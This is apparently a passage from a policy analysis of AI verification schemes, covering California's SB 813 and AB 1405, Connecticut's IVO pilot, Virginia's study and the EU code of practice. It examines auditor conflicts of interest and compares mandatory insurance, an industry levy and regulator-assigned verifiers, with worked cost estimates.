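California legislators removed the liability shield from SB 813 in two steps. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) describes an early version that gave civil immunity for harm caused by AI models that a private body had certified. The successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that legislators replaced the immunity with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, then dropped that too. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a court may treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

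The scheme is voluntary and takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. The state's Government Operations Agency then has a year to decide how it will designate IVOs. An IVO may take payment from the company it assesses at "reasonable market rates" if the payment doesn't depend on the result.

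The agency will learn about AI partly from the people it is supposed to supervise. Under the law, it must consult, as appropriate, with groups including auditors, IVOs and AI companies, and its working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. This may be the quickest way for a general-purpose state agency to learn the subject, but an IVO that helps write the criteria can steer them towards what it already does. Legislators were in a similar position, since Fathom, the non-profit that promotes IVOs, wrote model legislation and backed SB 813.

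A companion law, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), has stricter rules on conflicts of interest. From 2029, anyone who audits whether a company's AI controls comply with state law must register. Registered auditors may not evaluate systems or controls that they materially designed or operated for the company. They also may not assign anyone to the audit who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months.

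Individuals may not negotiate for a job with the company while taking part in its audit. If this rule had covered METR's assessment of Anthropic, the evaluator who was discussing a job there would have had to withdraw. An earlier draft also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit, but legislators removed that ban, so auditors can begin job talks as soon as their work on the audit ends.

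These rules cover only audits of compliance with state law, and SB 813 doesn't require IVOs to do such audits. Licensed accountants are exempt from the independence rules if they follow their profession's standards. Neither law mentions auditors or IVOs who train the agency's staff.

### Connecticut's pilot and Virginia's study

The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) lets the state's Department of Consumer Protection approve up to five IVOs for a pilot that runs from July 2027 to June 2030. Developers decide whether to take part. A certificate can serve as evidence in a private lawsuit over the kind of harm it covers, but not in a case brought by the state. The section on the pilot doesn't specify who pays the IVOs, or whether they may advise developers or train the department's staff. It does require applicants to describe their policies for avoiding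 conflicts of interest.

Each applicant proposes its own definition of acceptable risk, ways to measure it, and targets to meet. The department will probably know less about AI than the applicants do, so it may learn from an IVO what a safe model looks like and then use the same measures to judge the IVO. If those measures were wrong, the IVO could meet every target without anyone noticing the error. Approving several IVOs with different methods would expose some of these errors only if the department had two of them assess the same model.

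The department must evaluate its own pilot by the end of 2028, which creates a self-review threat. A research institute at the University of Connecticut will develop the criteria and report to a legislative committee a month later. The institute's role is the closest thing to an outside check on the licensing agency in any of the American laws and bills. But the evaluation is due only 18 months after the pilot starts, when the IVOs may have verified few models and serious harms will probably be too rare to measure.

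Under another section of the act, an outsider will help educate an overseer. The state's Attorney General is to set up a fellowship with a non-profit and consult it on who becomes the fellow. The fellow will help the office learn about AI and advise it on proposed legislation. This arrangement involves teaching but not judging, since nobody has asked the non-profit to grade the office, though the section doesn't prevent it from doing so later.

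Virginia has only ordered a study. The Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) directs a joint commission on technology to examine whether an IVO framework is feasible and report by November 1, 2026, according to BillTrack50. The legislature set aside $25,000 for the study, according to its *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). With that budget, the commission will probably rely on free advice, some of it from people who hope to become IVOs.

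### The EU's code of practice

Companies that sign the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to having qualified independent outsiders evaluate models that may pose systemic risks. They are exempt if the model is at least as safe as a comparable model already assessed, or if they search early and find no qualified evaluator.

No agency licenses the evaluators. The company chooses them, normally pays them, and is the first to decide whether anyone is qualified, so a company that wanted to avoid an evaluation could apply a very strict standard. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the companies. The code consists of promises by developers, so it doesn't regulate who trains the AI Office's staff or judges their competence.

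### What the American texts leave open

| Question | FRONTIER Act | California's SB 813 | Connecticut's pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who licenses or approves verifiers? | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Government Operations Agency | Department of Consumer Protection |
| Who selects the verifier? | Developer, which must have one | Developer, if it wants one | Developer, if it wants one |
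| Who pays? | Presumably the developer | The developer may | Not specified |
| May the verifier advise the developer? | It must recommend any fixes needed; regulations would settle the rest | Not specified, though AB 1405 stops registered auditors from checking their own work | Not specified, though it may require corrective action |
| May it train the agency's staff? | Not addressed in the licensing provisions | Not specified, though the agency may consult it | Not specified |
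| Who checks the agency's competence? | GAO reviews the market for verifiers | Nobody named | The department, with a university institute |

These gaps would let an agency hire an IVO to teach its staff how to assess AI risk. If legislators later asked whether the agency was competent, the agency could commission a review from the same IVO. The IVO would be judging staff it had taught, and it would depend on the same agency for its licence. A single clause could prevent this by barring IVOs and their affiliates from evaluating any agency that licenses them or that they have recently taught.

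### Mandatory insurance

The alternative that AI Frontiers prefers is mandatory liability insurance.

Suppose the law makes a developer insure against $1 billion of harm to others before it releases a model. The insurer sends in evaluators and puts the chance of a full $1 billion claim at 1% a year. It expects to pay out an average of $10 million a year, so it charges $13 million to cover its costs and make a profit. If the true chance is 3%, the insurer will pay out an average of $30 million a year and lose at least $17 million. It would be willing to pay $1 million for a stricter audit that revealed the mistake.

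The insurer can also put pressure on the developer by offering a lower premium if a fault is fixed, or by refusing cover, which would keep the model off the market. An insurer that ran courses for the developer's board would have a financial reason to check whether the directors had learned anything, since it would pay for their mistakes. It might still overrate its own course, and it would itself believe any errors it had taught them.

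Insurance works well for car crashes because insurers see thousands of claims a year and soon learn when their prices are wrong. AI disasters are much rarer. If five developers went four years without one, those 20 developer-years would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with an annual risk per developer of anywhere from almost zero to about 14%. The average yearly payout on a $1 billion policy could therefore be as high as about $140 million. Insurers could narrow the range by studying test results and smaller incidents, but they would get much of this information from the same few evaluators.

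A careless insurer could also look successful for a long time. If the chance of a claim is 3% a year, the insurer has a 74% chance of going ten years without one. Because developers would still choose who inspects them, the insurer's low prices and easy inspections would attract customers in the meantime.

Very large losses are a harder problem. Suppose a disaster would cost $100 billion and has a 1% chance each year, but the insurer could pay only $5 billion before going bankrupt. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, of which the insurer bears $50 million. A safeguard that cost $200 million a year and halved the risk would save the public an expected $500 million a year, but it would save the insurer only $25 million, so the insurer would have no financial reason to insist on it.

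Developers could pool their liability, as nuclear plant owners do. This would raise the amount available, but it might still be far below $100 billion. A government guarantee would compensate victims, but insurers would still have no stake in losses above their own limit. Mandatory insurance therefore looks promising for harms of up to perhaps a few billion dollars, but weak for the worst catastrophes. It also provides no check on the regulator's competence.

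### An industry levy

A levy on all large developers could pay for audits without letting any one developer withhold the money. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic audit costs about $300,000 to $600,000 and a deeper one costs $1 million or more.

Suppose five very large developers each have two basic audits a year, matching the FRONTIER Act's minimum of a report every six months, and one deeper audit. The fund also pays a second auditor to repeat one audit in five, the same proportion as in the Gujarat experiment on pollution audits.

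| Yearly cost | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ten basic audits | $3.0 million | $6.0 million |
| Five deeper audits at $1 million | $5.0 million | $5.0 million |
| Repeats of one audit in five | $1.6 million | $2.2 million |
| Administration at 10% | $1.0 million | $1.3 million |
| Total | $10.6 million | $14.5 million |

Divided equally, the levy would come to between $2.1 million and $2.9 million per developer. That is less than 0.1% of a very large developer's AI spending, which the FRONTIER Act's threshold implies is at least $3.3 billion a year. If the deeper audits cost $5 million each, the high estimate for the whole levy would rise to about $41 million, or 0.25% of the developers' combined spending at that threshold.

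The 10% allowance for administration may be too low. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), the Government Operations Agency expected an earlier version of the auditor registry to cost $5 million to $10 million a year. Adding $10 million instead of 10% would raise the table's high estimate to $23.2 million, which these developers could still easily afford.

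Finding enough evaluators would be harder. If one evaluator costs $300,000 a year, including overheads, the $13.2 million of audits in the high estimate would occupy 44 people full time, a noticeable share of a field with only a few hundred specialists.

The FRONTIER Act would have the Under Secretary charge large developers a fee to cover the cost of registering them. Congress could add the cost of audits to that fee, so it would not need a new way to collect the money. But if Congress changed only the fee, developers would still choose their own auditors.

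### Assignment by a regulator

A regulator could choose the verifier instead, as the researchers chose auditors in Gujarat. The FRONTIER Act would move partly towards this by letting the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings, but the bill doesn't guarantee that a different IVO would carry it out.

Assignment makes verifiers less dependent on developers but more dependent on the regulator, which could worsen their conflict of interest if they are asked to judge the regulator's competence. A verifier that gets its work from an agency would have a reason to rate the agency favorably, and a second reason if it had also trained the agency's staff.

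Drawing verifiers by lot from a qualified list would help, because the agency could not reward a verifier for praising it. A body that receives no verification assignments, such as GAO or a university that has not taught the agency's staff, should still review the agency.

### The case for letting developers choose

Even audits by verifiers that developers choose have met resistance. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes an objection to the "aggressive auditing regime" in draft federal legislation. Defenders of developer choice argue that private verifiers are closer to the technology than any agency, can update their standards faster, and have to compete.

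Speed matters because the FRONTIER Act gives an IVO seven days to report a decision that an earlier favourable verdict no longer holds. A verifier that already knew the developer's systems could meet that deadline, while one assigned after an incident might still be arranging access. But a regulator could avoid the delay by assigning each verifier for a fixed term, such as three years. If the term were not renewable, the verifier would also have less to gain from pleasing the developer.

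Developers are also well placed to find experts. They know which parts of their systems are hardest to judge, and can search worldwide for specialists, which a state consumer protection department probably can't do. But they also know which specialists are least likely to cause them trouble. The FRONTIER Act would let IVOs subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists, who would face the same conflict-of-interest rules. A regulator could therefore assign the lead verifier and let it find the specialists.

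One drawback of assigning verifiers is that a bad one might keep getting work. A developer free to switch can drop a verifier that is slow, expensive or attached to obsolete tests. But it can drop a strict verifier just as easily, and outsiders would struggle to tell the two cases apart. Competition may even make verdicts worse when evaluators compete for business from those they judge, as rating agencies do.

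As a compromise, developers could propose a shortlist from which the regulator would draw one name, but verifiers would still want to please developers to get on the shortlists. It might do less harm to let a developer reject an assigned verifier for a stated reason, such as missed deadlines or a lack of expertise, and have the regulator publish that reason.
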